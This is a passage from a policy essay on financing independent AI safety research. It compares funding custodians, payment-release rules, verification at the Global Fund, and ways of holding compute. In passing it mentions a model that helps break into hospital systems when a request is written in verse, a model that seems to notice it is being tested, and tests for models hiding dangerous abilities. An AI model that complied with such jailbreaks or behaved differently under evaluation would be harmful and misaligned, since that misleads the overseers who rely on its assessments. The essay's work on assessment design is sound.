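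Critics also objected to the foundation's purpose. Philip Morris International was selling a device that heats tobacco without burning it, so research into safer alternatives suited its business plans even if it never gave the foundation instructions. Yvette van der Eijk, Lisa Bero and Ruth Malone studied the foundation's legal documents in 2019 and concluded that they did not support its claims of independence. Another group found from the foundation's tax return that it spent more on communications than on research grants in 2018. That comparison is a little unfair, since 2018 was the foundation's first year and research grants take time to award.

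The renewal problem did arise. In 2020 the two sides amended the pledge, cutting payments to $35 million a year from 2022. In 2023 they ended it with a final payment of $122.5 million. The foundation later renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would take no more money from the tobacco industry.

The foundation was a poor custodian for this money, whether or not its staff were honest. It needed good researchers to apply for its grants and other people to believe the results, and much of the field would do neither. Its defenders can fairly say that it is hard to name a finding the company suppressed.

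| Point of influence | Health Effects Institute | Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | The EPA and vehicle makers must agree | BP appointed half, the Gulf states half | The company said it had no part in running the foundation |
| Agenda | A five-year plan, after hearing from sponsors | The board, within five agreed themes | The foundation, within a purpose that suited its funder |
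| Projects | An expert committee, by competition | The board, after outside review | The foundation |
| Data | The institute sees everything | Researchers deposit it in a public archive | The foundation owns it |
| Publication | Every result, with a commentary | Researchers need no permission | The foundation promised freedom to publish |
| Renewal | Every five years, by both sides | None, because the total was fixed | One company, which negotiated a cut after three years |

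On paper, the tobacco foundation resembles the others in several rows of the table. The clearest differences are that its only funder had a commercial interest in its purpose, and that nobody with an opposing interest helped choose who ran it.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project pays researchers outside the big AI companies to work on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, created it in 2025. According to Business Today, OpenAI promised it $7.5 million in February 2026, bringing its total funding to more than £27 million (about $34 million). Renaissance Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, administers OpenAI's grant.

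In this arrangement, a company gives the money and a non-state body handles it, but a government institute runs the process that decides who receives it. The custodian is therefore not wholly outside the state.

That may be a strength, since the institute can provide some of the counterweight that the EPA provides at HEI. OpenAI said that its money would not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and would only increase the number of approved projects that get funded. This is easy to believe, even from the funder, because the institute already had applications to choose from. Individual grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million.

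Access looks weaker, because grantees may receive computing power and expert guidance, but the reported terms give them no right to examine OpenAI's unreleased models. The projects cover fields such as cryptography, game theory and computational complexity, where much work needs no such access. However, a team that wanted to check OpenAI's own safety claims would find it harder without that access.

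OpenAI also decides alone whether to give again. Its grant is about 22 percent of the total, so the fund could continue without it. The government has mixed interests because it wants AI companies to invest in Britain and its institute needs their cooperation to test their models.

### A common fund to pay the assessors

Paying for an assessment of a particular company's model invites more pressure than paying for general research, because a bad result can delay a product. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that many assessors are small and could become dependent on one AI company's contracts. They propose that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors so that no company could reward a lenient one with more work.

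Under the proposal, each company would contribute 0.05 percent of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

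The formula may miss most rented computing power, because rent is not usually capital spending. A developer that builds data centres for $40 billion would pay $20 million, while a rival that rents computing power for $10 billion a year might pay almost nothing. Charging for all the computing power a company uses, whether owned or rented, would be fairer and harder to avoid.

The proposal is also vague about who would appoint the nonprofit's board. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, convene the founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by enlarging its AI Safety Fund. If the Forum also chose the first directors, the companies would still be choosing the people who pick their assessors.

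Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from a German association that more than 20 businessmen founded to inspect boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now test cars and certify medical devices. But one of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and a Paris appeals court later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The manufacturer had chosen and paid its certifier, an arrangement that the proposed fund would end.

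### An accountability body with a cap on contributions

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), published in October, contains a term sheet for a body with a narrower job. AI companies, and the investors and others who use or fund AI, would state publicly who can stop a dangerous decision inside their organisation and who checks it from outside. The body would judge whether each statement names a person, a date, a number and a stopping power that someone has used or tested. An honest admission that the power is untested would also count. The body would not inspect models or certify them as safe.

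The terms address most of the six points. The body would have five to seven members, with no seat for any company or investment fund it judges. Members would serve three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove them. A funder could see a judgement early only if it was the organisation being judged, and that organisation's reply would appear unchanged beside the judgement. Participating laboratories and asset owners would pay a levy, and no contributor could provide more than 20 percent. The body would need two years of funding before it published anything.

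The cap requires at least five contributors, and in practice more. If five companies each pay $2 million a year and one leaves, each of the other four provides 25 percent of the funding, which exceeds the cap. With eight equal contributors, the body could lose three and still comply. Its two years of reserves would give it time to find replacements.

A cap on each contributor's share does less to limit funders' influence if the contributors want the same thing. Five AI developers may compete fiercely for customers but all prefer mild judgements. Adding asset owners helps only a little, because a pension fund with a large holding in an AI company also loses money when that company has to delay a model. HEI's two main funders had different interests, since one was the agency that regulated the other.

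The term sheet doesn't specify who would choose the first members, which may be the most important appointment of all. There is also a tension in the wider proposal. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same independent body to administer a common fund that pays evaluators inside the AI companies. A body that hires evaluators needs staff, technical knowledge and contracts, and the term sheet provides for little of this. (Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends, as they disclose.)

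*An IAEA for AI* (2026), an individual's open letter to two Anthropic staff members, is more ambitious. It proposes that Anthropic put up about $1 billion to start an international agency that would verify how much computing power developers use in training. The money would stay in escrow until a set number of other contributors had joined, so Anthropic would not have to act alone. The letter treats the danger of a dominant donor as serious and would make payment a condition of recognition as a legitimate frontier developer. But it lists "a hand in writing the rules" among the benefits of paying. Companies would then be buying the influence that the escrow and broad membership were supposed to prevent.

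### Why non-profit status isn't enough

A nonprofit can't pay profits to owners, but that rule doesn't determine who appoints its board, who decides what it studies or who pays next year's salaries. HEI and the smoke-free foundation were nonprofits. So is the OpenAI Foundation, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board.

A nonprofit's staff can have money at stake too. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors may come from AI companies and hold shares they can't yet sell. Suppose an assessor at a charity has $2 million of shares in the developer whose model she is testing. If her harsh report lowers the share price by 5 percent, she loses $100,000. She may also hope to return to the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want assessors to disclose their financial relationships, and a waiting period for anyone who moves between an AI company and an auditor in either direction.

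A strict rule would leave few people to do the work, because many who understand the most capable models have worked for the companies that build them. A custodian could let such a person advise on how a system works and have someone without shares in those companies write the conclusions.

### Terms that the cases support

The best-supported safeguard is to give someone with an opposing interest a real say in appointing the board. HEI and the Gulf initiative both did this, and both published results that were unwelcome to their funders. Two cases don't prove that the safeguard works, and both had government pressure behind them. For an AI fund, the party with the opposing interest might be a regulator, or insurers who would have to pay for the damage if a model did harm. A civil society representative chosen by the companies would be a weak substitute.

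Multi-year funding also seems worth insisting on. The ten-year total protected the Gulf researchers, while the tobacco foundation depended on a pledge that its only funder could renegotiate. HEI's five-year renewals lie in between. They let sponsors drop a custodian that is no longer useful, which a funder may reasonably want, but they leave the custodian vulnerable every fifth year. Staggering the renewal dates would reduce this risk. If a fifth of the money came up for renewal each year, a sponsor angered by one report couldn't cancel everything at once.

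The agenda is harder to protect, because sponsors often know which questions matter. HEI lets them suggest priorities but does not let them choose studies. A custodian could go a little further and reserve part of its budget, perhaps 20 percent, for questions no sponsor proposed. In the chatbot example, this reserve might fund a study of loneliness if the company preferred to talk about conversation practice.

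The rules for publishing findings need an exception that air pollution research rarely needs, because a report explaining how to make a model help with a biological weapon could do harm if everyone could read it. But if the developer decides what is too dangerous to publish, it can also hide findings that are merely embarrassing. The terms could allow a delay of, say, 90 days while the developer fixes the problem, and let the custodian decide whether any details must stay secret for longer. The custodian would still disclose that it had found a serious problem.

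The precedents are least helpful on access. Vehicle makers couldn't stop anyone from measuring the air over Ohio, and BP couldn't close the Gulf of Mexico to researchers, but an AI developer can refuse to let outsiders examine an unreleased model. A common fund's contribution agreement should therefore require access, listing the models, records and staff that assessors may see and how quickly the company must respond. If the company refuses access, the custodian should keep the contribution and publish the refusal.

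## Releasing money and checking what was delivered

After choosing a custodian, a funder has to decide when the money is released and who checks the work. The loosest *release rule* requires only that the money serve the pool's purpose, and the strictest allows no payment until someone has confirmed the result.

### Four release rules

A hypothetical project shows how the rules differ. A funder wants a test that reveals whether an AI model is hiding a dangerous ability. The work will cost $3 million a year for three years and may not succeed. After two years and $6 million, the team learns that its method doesn't work.

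With *full payment in advance*, the funder hands over $9 million at the start and carries all the risk. The custodian can hire people for three years, and no later dispute can interrupt the work. Canada paid its research foundations this way. But a team with $3 million left and salaries to pay has little reason to announce that its method has failed, so it is tempted to carry on.

With *yearly budgets*, the funder approves each year's spending beforehand, as public agencies do for the RACER Trust. The funder loses $6 million and keeps the last $3 million. The custodian is tempted to spend everything before the year ends, since an unspent balance suggests that it asked for too much. It is also tempted to save good news for the month before the next approval. And it bears the risk that the funder may have a bad year, which has nothing to do with the custodian's work.

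With *tranches on milestones*, the funder pays the $9 million in instalments, one each time the custodian reaches an agreed point, such as a working prototype. If the project fails, the funder loses the instalments it has paid, and the custodian loses whatever it has spent since the last one. The custodian will try to negotiate milestones it is sure to reach and leave the hard part until the end. NorthStar worked under a strict version of these terms at Vermont Yankee, where it was paid only after completing each task.

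With *payment on verified results*, the funder pays only if an outsider confirms that the test works. The custodian bears the whole $6 million loss if it fails, and will want compensation for that risk. If the chance of success is 60 percent and failure always shows up after two years, the expected cost is $7.8 million, so the custodian needs a $13 million reward for success to break even on average. A small charity couldn't finance the work while waiting to be paid. The custodian is also tempted to take on only safe projects and to exaggerate what it achieved.

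Funders who pay for reported results can overpay when the reports are exaggerated. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, paid poor countries $20 for each additional child they immunised. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official figures with household surveys. The official figures showed 13.9 million additional children immunised, while the surveys supported about 7.4 million. Gavi had paid about $290 million, but payments based on the surveys would have come to about $150 million. Some of the difference may have been due to bad record-keeping, but the payments gave nobody a reason to correct it.

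Real grants often mix rules for releasing money. Center for Global Development's *Aligning Incentives, Accelerating Impact* (2015) places grant designs on a continuum, from paying for inputs such as salaries to paying for results.

### How the Global Fund divides the work

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria supports health programmes in more than 100 countries. It began as a Swiss foundation in 2002, but it isn't purely non-state, because governments sit on its board alongside charities, companies and people living with the diseases. Its structure is a useful example here because different bodies hold the money, spend it and check the results.

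The World Bank holds the pool as trustee. The pool contained $4.79 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Global Fund's *Annual Financial Report 2025*. The Bank invests the money and transfers it when instructed, but says it has no decision-making authority over funds of this kind (World Bank, 2024).

The Fund's board approves grants, and its staff in Geneva manage them. In each country a committee of officials, charities and others applies for money and nominates a *principal recipient*, often the health ministry, to run the programme. The Fund has no offices in these countries and instead hires a *local fund agent*, in many cases an accounting firm, to check the recipient's reports and advise Geneva. An inspector general, who answers to the board, audits grants and investigates fraud.

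The Fund chooses and pays the agent, so a recipient can't choose a lenient one. A recipient that wants to cheat has to deceive an outsider who knows the country. An agent may do its job badly, but it can't spend the money. The checking is also cheap. Local agents cost $39.4 million in 2025, about 1 percent of the roughly $3.8 billion the Fund disbursed in grants, and the inspector general's office spent another $11.8 million.

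### Did good performance bring more money?

The Fund intended to base its payments on performance. Until late 2013, a grant could last five years, and after two years the staff rated it and decided how much to pay for the remaining three.

*Performance-based financing at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria* (Fan, Duran and colleagues, 2013) traces the seven steps from results to payment. The Fund calculated what percentage of each target the recipient had met. It averaged these percentages in two ways, converted each average to a letter grade and combined the two grades into one. Staff could then adjust that grade. The final grade indicated a range of payments, but staff could choose an amount outside it.

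The researchers analysed 508 grants made between 2003 and 2012. After they allowed for other factors, an HIV grant rated one step higher on the five-step scale was about 10 percentage points more likely to receive any money in the second phase. The difference was about 17 points for malaria grants and practically zero for tuberculosis grants.

Ratings had no detectable connection with the size of the second payment for any of the three diseases. The best predictor was the size of the first payment, and a 1 percent larger first payment was associated with a second payment about 1 percent larger. A recipient that did well was more likely to keep its grant, at least for HIV and malaria, but it couldn't expect a larger one.

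Discretion in the system probably explains part of this. Fan and colleagues also examined individual scorecards from five countries that had received especially large sums. At least 42 percent of the grants scored fell outside the range that their rating indicated, and staff had adjusted about a third of the ratings. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the ratings because the Fund didn't publish all the underlying data.

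The Fund has a reasonable defence, because a country with a severe epidemic and a weak health ministry may miss its targets, and cutting its grant could lead to deaths. Countries with more cases did receive more money for HIV and tuberculosis, which suggests that the staff were weighing need against performance. Fan and colleagues still wanted the Fund to tie a stated portion of each grant to one simple, independently checked measure of health coverage or outcomes. That seems a good compromise, because the Fund could still allocate the rest according to need.

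An early review by GAO, Congress's auditor, raised doubts about the reports behind the ratings. Many recipients had limited means of monitoring their own programmes, and the Fund had not recorded why it paid some that reported meeting few targets. Several recipients said they had met their targets by quickly redirecting funds, which may have been good management or may have left work without targets short of money.

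Good performance also doesn't protect a recipient if the funder runs short. The Global Fund worried that donors wouldn't pay what they had pledged, so in May 2025 it began cutting $1.43 billion, or 11 percent, from country budgets it had already approved. The inspector general had paused country audits early that year so that health programmes could deal with the disruption. The pause was understandable, but it reduced checking while budgets were changing fast.

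### Fake invoices in Malawi

In 2020 and 2021, a principal recipient of Global Fund grants in Malawi ran campaigns to spray homes against mosquitoes. A vehicle supplier submitted fake invoices, and the recipient's finance staff made fraudulent payments, according to the inspector general's findings in the fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Records were so poor that investigators couldn't tell whether other spending on vehicle hire was genuine. The recipient dismissed the staff involved and stopped dealing with the suppliers.

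The Global Fund's *Recoveries Report* (2026) lists a demand for repayment of about $126,000 from a malaria grant in Malawi. The demand appears to concern the same fraud. By the end of March 2026, around five years after the spraying, the Fund had a written promise to repay about $104,000 but had received no cash.

Delays of this kind are common. The inspector general's investigations identified $17.2 million of non-compliant spending in 2025. They took an average of 33 months to produce a draft report for publication, against a target of 20. At that pace, an investigation opened at the start of a three-year grant would produce its draft only three months before the grant ended. Over three years, the Fund's staff completed on time only 20 percent of the improvements they had agreed with the inspector general.

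If a country doesn't repay, the Global Fund can cut its next allocation by twice the debt. After recipients in the Democratic Republic of Congo failed to account for $3.9 million in advances, the Fund cut the country's future funding by $7.9 million. The threat can work. When Papua New Guinea's government repaid $346,000, the Fund reversed a cut of the same size.

But the penalty falls largely on patients, who didn't take the money. In March 2026 the Fund cut South Africa's allocation by $6.4 million over a debt left by a former recipient. The Fund's staff say they want to make such cuts only in exceptional cases. A funder of safety research would face a similar problem if it punished a dishonest custodian by shrinking the research budget. It would do better to recover the loss from the custodian's own reserves or from a guarantee.

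### Judging safety research

A funder of malaria programmes can check delivery by counting mosquito nets. In AI safety research, the easiest things to count are papers and *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do or is inclined to do. A custodian might report 40 papers and 200 evaluations in a year, and a clerk could confirm both numbers in an afternoon. But the papers may be wrong, and the evaluations may be the same simple test run on 200 versions of a model. Three outcomes are harder to fake than these counts.

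One is a method that another team can replicate. The team repeats the experiment from the written instructions and gets the same result within a margin that everyone agreed on beforehand. Replication is a demanding standard even in established fields. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repetitions did. Trivial results can also replicate, so someone still has to judge whether a result was worth finding.

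A tool is more likely to be valuable if other people use it. If a developer delays a model because of a custodian's test, the developer probably learned something from the test. Downloads are much weaker evidence of value, since people download many tools they never use. Popularity can also mislead, because developers may prefer a test that their models always pass.

The most direct evidence is a defect that the custodian found and the developer fixed. For example, the custodian shows that a model will help someone break into a hospital's computers if the request is in verse. The developer changes the model, and the custodian tries again with poems the developer hasn't seen, because the developer could block the original ones without removing the weakness.

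Finding no defects may mean that the model is sound or that nobody looked hard. Paying per defect encourages the custodian to report one weakness as ten. The funder can instead pay for a thorough search and require a record of everything the team tried. Payment also shouldn't depend on positive results, because a team that proves a popular safety technique useless can save other people years of work. The Health Effects Institute's rule of publishing every result would suit AI research too.

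### When the target displaces the goal

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. In a disputed example from research, the Australian government began in the 1990s to distribute some university funding by counting publications. Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, found that the number of papers rose, with the biggest increase in less-cited journals. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) reanalysed the case in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and disputed that the quality of Australian research had fallen.

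A numerical target can draw even an honest researcher away from important work. She might have 40 working weeks and a target of 40 evaluations, each of which takes a week. Then a model gives a strange answer that suggests it has detected that it is being tested. This may be the most important thing she sees that year, but finding out why it happened would take eight weeks and add nothing to her total, so she would miss the target by a fifth. If her job depends on the number, she will probably note the answer and move on.

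Holmström and Milgrom (1991) generalised this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. When an agent has several duties and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable duties draw effort away from the rest. Weaker rewards may therefore produce better work overall. This is a good argument for tying only a modest part of a research grant to measured targets.

If a funder relies on expert judgement instead of fixed targets, outsiders may not be able to tell why it made a decision. This happened at the Global Fund, where nobody outside could tell why staff had changed a rating or a payment. A workable compromise is to let experts override a measure if they publish their reasons.

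### An illustration: $30 million over three years

The Center for Global Development sets out the main choices a funder must make when designing a grant that pays partly for results: how much of the money depends on results, which indicators count, how they determine payment and how to verify them. The following terms illustrate how a funder might make those choices for a programme that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

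The custodian expects to spend $8.5 million a year, or $25.5 million in all. The other $4.5 million is for overruns and for following up odd results. A bank holds the pool and pays out as follows:

| When | Payment | Evidence due | Withheld if the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $12 million | A published plan of the dangers to test for, and signed access agreements with two AI developers | The whole payment, until the documents are ready |
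| Month 12 | $9 million | An outside laboratory has repeated two tests and obtained matching results | $2 million |
| Month 24 | $7 million | For each serious defect, a dated report to the developer and a retest after the fix; if there were none, a full record of the search | $1 million |
| Month 36 | $2 million | Two organisations that the custodian doesn't pay have used its tests in a real decision, and it has published all its results, apart from details that would be dangerous to release | $2 million |

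Once work begins, $5 million, or one-sixth of the total, depends on results. The custodian could miss either the month 12 or the month 24 target and still pay its staff to the end. If it missed both, it would be $500,000 short in the third year and would have to trim the work. By comparison, the Global Fund's standard agreement with its national committees lets the Fund withhold up to 30 percent of a year's money for each missed indicator, so three misses could cost a committee 90 percent of its annual funding and make it hard to fix the problems.

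The sum at month 24 is the smallest because the outcome depends partly on other people. A developer may refuse to fix a defect, and the custodian shouldn't lose money for that if it reported the problem and offered a retest.

The funder and the custodian jointly appoint an independent verifier, for a fixed fee, to check the evidence. The verifier waits until the custodian has finished the tests before choosing which two the outside laboratory will repeat, so the custodian can't prepare two easy ones for inspection. At the Global Fund's rate of about 1 percent, verification would cost $300,000. Repeating experiments is probably more expensive than checking a clinic's records, so the funder might set aside $1.5 million on top of the $30 million.

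If the custodian disputes the verifier's finding, a panel of three decides. The funder names one member, the custodian names another, and those two choose the chair. The panel considers only whether the evidence meets the written terms. The bank pays the undisputed part of the tranche on time, and if the panel hasn't ruled within 30 days, it pays the rest as well. Otherwise, a funder could withhold the disputed money by prolonging the argument.

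The custodian has six months to correct a failure and collect the withheld money. If it doesn't, the money goes to another team to attempt the same work. The money doesn't return to the funder, because a funder that was refunded whenever the verifier found a failure would have a reason to hope for one.

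## Holding computing power instead of money

The release rules described so far suit money, which can stay in a bank until the custodian has earned it. Computing time can't be saved this way. If a custodian has 1,000 chips and its researchers use only 700 of them tonight, it loses a night's work from the other 300. If a funder suspends access for three months while a panel settles a dispute, nobody gets those three months of computing back, whoever wins. A funder should therefore be slower to suspend compute than to withhold a payment, and a custodian should have other work ready for idle chips.

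### An asset that ages and needs running

Chips also age, but companies disagree about how fast, with some arguing for a long useful life and others for about three years, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The estimate affects reported profits, because a company that spreads a chip's cost over more years records less of it each year. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of stretching the period to raise reported profits, which he called fraud, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*.

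Rental prices in 2026 have supported the longer estimates of chips' useful life. Even Nvidia's A100, a chip about six years old, cost more to rent in October than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Prices probably rose because demand for AI computing grew faster than supply. That could reverse, and a custodian that held only ageing chips would then see its pool lose value even if it had spent none of it.

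Someone also has to run the chips, and a charity that is given them may have no site with enough power. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 chips need more than a megawatt before cooling. They also need engineers to replace failed parts. SMM, a Chinese firm that tracks market prices, reports that equipment cabinets are moving from 7 or 10 kilowatts to 20 kilowatts with liquid cooling, and that power grids can't expand as quickly as computing capacity.

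The supplier's interests matter more with computing power than with cash. A bank that holds a clean-up fund gains nothing if a reactor is demolished badly. But a company that supplies computing power may build AI models itself or sell most of its capacity to companies that do, so researchers who find a fault in one of those models may embarrass their supplier or its best customer.

### Four ways to hold compute

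A custodian can own chips and keep them in its own building, or pay a data centre to house them. It can also buy *reserved capacity*, which means a provider sets aside chips for a fixed period at a fixed price. *Provider credits* are a balance that the recipient can spend with only one provider, usually at that provider's current prices and before an expiry date. A funder can also give cash earmarked for compute, which the recipient may spend with any provider.

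| Form | Who can switch off access | Who may see the researchers' work | If rents fall | If rents rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | The custodian, and any data centre that houses them | The custodian | The chips lose resale value but do the same work | The chips gain value |
| Reserved capacity | The provider, within the contract | The provider, unless encryption or the contract prevents it | The custodian overpays until the contract ends | The custodian pays less than the market until the contract ends |
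| Provider credits | The provider, often under its general terms | The provider, with the same exceptions | The credits buy more hours | The credits buy fewer hours |
| Earmarked cash | Whoever holds the cash, and the chosen provider | The chosen provider, with the same exceptions | The cash buys more hours | The cash buys fewer hours |

If a provider closes a research team's account, the team can spend its remaining earmarked cash elsewhere, but it can't do the same with credits. For example, a team might use a company's cloud credits to test that company's own chatbot. If the company closes the account, perhaps a week before the chatbot's release, the team has to find new money as well as new machines.

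Even without looking at the data, a provider can tell from its billing records who booked, say, 500 chips, when and for how long. *Confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it, can hide the contents of an experiment but not its size or timing. A team testing unreleased models would do well to rent from a company that doesn't compete with the models' developers.

World Journal reports that by August 2026, customers who had reserved computing capacity under fixed-price contracts in the previous two years were paying less than the market rate. The provider can raise the price when those contracts end, so a five-year research programme with a two-year reservation still has three years of price risk.

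Buying chips outright avoids that risk, if they last. In September 2026, SMM found an H100 server on offer in China for 3.4 million yuan. The highest monthly rent for one in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan, so the purchase price equals 40 months' rent. If the server is useful for only three years, renting is cheaper even before counting the owner's electricity bill. If it lasts six years and rents don't change, buying saves about 2.7 million yuan, minus the cost of power, space and staff. This comparison is rough, because SMM warns that a single quote can't establish the market price.

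### What $50 million a year buys

In October 2026 the data-centre operator Nebius raised its price for renting an H100 chip without a long contract from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At the new price, $50 million buys about 11.1 million hours, enough to run nearly 1,270 chips continuously for a year. The table shows what the same annual budget buys over five years if prices fall or rise by 30 percent a year.

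| Year | Hourly price if falling | Hours bought (millions) | Hourly price if rising | Hours bought (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.50 | 11.1 | $4.50 | 11.1 |
| 2 | $3.15 | 15.9 | $5.85 | 8.5 |
| 3 | $2.21 | 22.7 | $7.61 | 6.6 |
| 4 | $1.54 | 32.4 | $9.89 | 5.1 |
| 5 | $1.08 | 46.3 | $12.85 | 3.9 |
| Total | | 128 | | 35 |

The same $250 million buys more than three and a half times as much computing if prices fall as it does if they rise. By the fifth year, the budget supports about 5,280 chips if prices fall and 440 if they rise.

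Rents can realistically move in either direction over a few months. Early in 2026 H100 rents fell to about 23 percent below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), and by October they were well above it. Two reports of the same data put the rise at 35 and 54 percent. Five such rises in a row seem much less likely than five falls, because high rents encourage manufacturers to make more chips. But the falling column also makes the budget look more useful than it would be, because an H100 will be about nine years old in the fifth year, and a team that needs the newest chips won't benefit much from cheap hours on old ones.

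A custodian that could fix the price at $4.50 for all five years would get 56 million hours whatever happened. It would give up 73 million hours if prices fell and gain 20 million if they rose. Fixing the price for half the budget narrows the range to 45–92 million hours. Fixing half seems sensible for a programme with permanent staff, who need a reliable minimum every year but can use extra computing when it is cheap.

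How much computing power a sum buys also depends on whose prices are used. World Journal put H100 rents at close to $3 an hour in August, using figures from the data firm Silicon Data. At $3, the first $50 million would buy 16.7 million hours, about 50% more than at the Nebius price. A donor that promises "$50 million of compute" should specify whose prices it is using, or promise a number of hours on a named type of chip. If it promises hours, the donor bears the risk of price changes. A promise in hours is also easier to check than a percentage of an undisclosed total, which is what OpenAI offered in 2023.

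### Nvidia's gift to British researchers

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. It is meant for research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nvidia said it would pay for $50 million of access a year to machines in the UK, through cloud companies in its partner programme.

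Most of the compute is for the wider British safety and security research community. The rest will support three groups. BOLD, a laboratory led by the University of Oxford, works on AI systems that learn and operate alongside people. SOFAIR, led by University College London, studies open-source AI designs. Imperial College London works on safety engineering and robotics.

In its announcement, Nvidia did not say who would choose among the other applicants. It also left the choice of providers, technical design and commercial terms for later agreement. These decisions will determine how much the gift is worth, since the number of computing hours depends on the price and the researchers' privacy depends on the provider. Under the announcement's legal notice, the donation's value, timing and delivery are not guaranteed. Such notices are routine, but a professor would be wise to see a signed contract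 before hiring people to use the chips.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the work. Its partners run Nvidia chips, so some of the money may come back to it as sales. The programme will include research that uses OpenShell and Sentry, two Nvidia products for running agents securely. Making widely used software safer is a good use of the compute, but a team that wants to study weaknesses in Nvidia's products, or to work on a competitor's, should have an equal chance of getting it. One way to ensure this would be to let the UK AI Security Institute choose the projects, as it does for the Alignment Project, with Nvidia taking no part.

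### The Huang foundation and CoreWeave

The foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori has bought computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave and donated it to universities and nonprofit institutes. By May 2026 the gift was worth $108.3 million, according to CNA's *Nvidia CEO's foundation buys $108 million of AI computing from CoreWeave*. Nix (2026) reported in *Nvidia-Aktie* that the foundation made a record commitment of $350 million in November. The computing time is for science and AI research in general, not specifically for safety.

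Here the donor decides which institutions benefit, and CoreWeave, a company close to the donor, supplies the machines. CoreWeave rents out Nvidia's chips. In January 2026 Nvidia invested $2 billion in it, becoming its second-largest shareholder at the time. Under a $6.3 billion agreement, Nvidia must buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, so a charitable purchase of that capacity could save Nvidia money. Nvidia also planned to give some recipients free engineering help, which is useful but brings its staff close to the recipients' research.

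The commercial benefit is probably small. CoreWeave expects revenue of at least $13 billion in 2026, according to CFi.CN's *黄仁勋基金会3.5亿算力订单曝光 CoreWeave反弹潜力获关注* (2026), so $108 million is less than 1 percent of it. When compute is scarce, CoreWeave could probably sell the same hours to someone else. The researchers get computing time they might not have been able to afford.

A larger concern is that the donor's wealth and the supplier's financial health both depend on Nvidia. CoreWeave's shares fell 6.4 percent after Huang resigned from Nvidia in November (International Business Times, *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds*, 2026). Huang came back later that month, and the foundation's assets rose by about $2.3 billion in a day (Borrelli, *Lori Huang's Nvidia-funded foundation gained about $2.3 billion in a day*, 2026). A bad year for Nvidia could leave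 the foundation with less to give just when its supplier was struggling.

CoreWeave isn't obviously about to fail. CFi.CN reported that the company's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, and that customers had placed orders worth $132.5 billion. But CoreWeave lost $709 million in that quarter, largely because of interest on debt taken on to expand, and by December its shares had fallen 63 percent from the year's high. If a provider goes bankrupt, customers who have paid in advance may have to seek repayment alongside its other creditors. A custodian can limit its losses by paying monthly and keeping copies of its data elsewhere.

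Borrelli also reported that most of the foundation's payouts go to a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. Money can stay there for years before it reaches anyone doing the work. Donated compute has an advantage here because it is worthless unless somebody uses it.

### Charitable owners and charitable users

Voltage Park, sometimes cited as an example of a charity holding compute, was set up to rent its chips to customers. When it started in 2023, Reuters reported that the Navigation Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb, owned it and that it had bought about 24,000 H100 chips for $500 million. A charity's ownership affects who receives the profits, but it doesn't in itself give charitable researchers access to the chips.

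The NSF, the US government's science funding agency, announced that Voltage Park would donate one million H100 hours to a national programme that offers computing to researchers. That is enough to run about 114 chips for a year and would cost $4.5 million at the Nebius price. Voltage Park said it would work with the programme's staff to match researchers to suitable machines, so the company and the government-led programme would share the job of allocation. The projects cover science, engineering, health and climate.

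In January 2026 Voltage Park merged with Lightning AI, a software company. The combined business uses the Lightning AI name, has more than 35,000 chips and sells computing power to developers and companies. Anyone hoping to rely on the charitable connection would need to know how much of the merged company the Navigation Fund owns and whether it has any say over who uses the chips.

The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, is closer to being a custodian of compute for safety research. Since 2023 it has given safety researchers free time on a cluster that began with 256 A100 chips. It chooses the users itself, so the people deciding which projects get the chips know the field and have no cloud business to promote. Running continuously, 256 chips provide 2.2 million hours a year, about a fifth of what $50 million would buy at the Nebius price, and the A100 is an older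 chip.

### The Just Compute proposal

*Just Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes doing this on a much larger scale. A new American charity would raise billions of dollars, buy the latest chips and share them among academics and nonprofits. It would support AI safety, AI ethics and scientific uses of AI. Donors could earmark gifts for a particular field, though a fixed portion might be reserved for whatever the charity considered most important.

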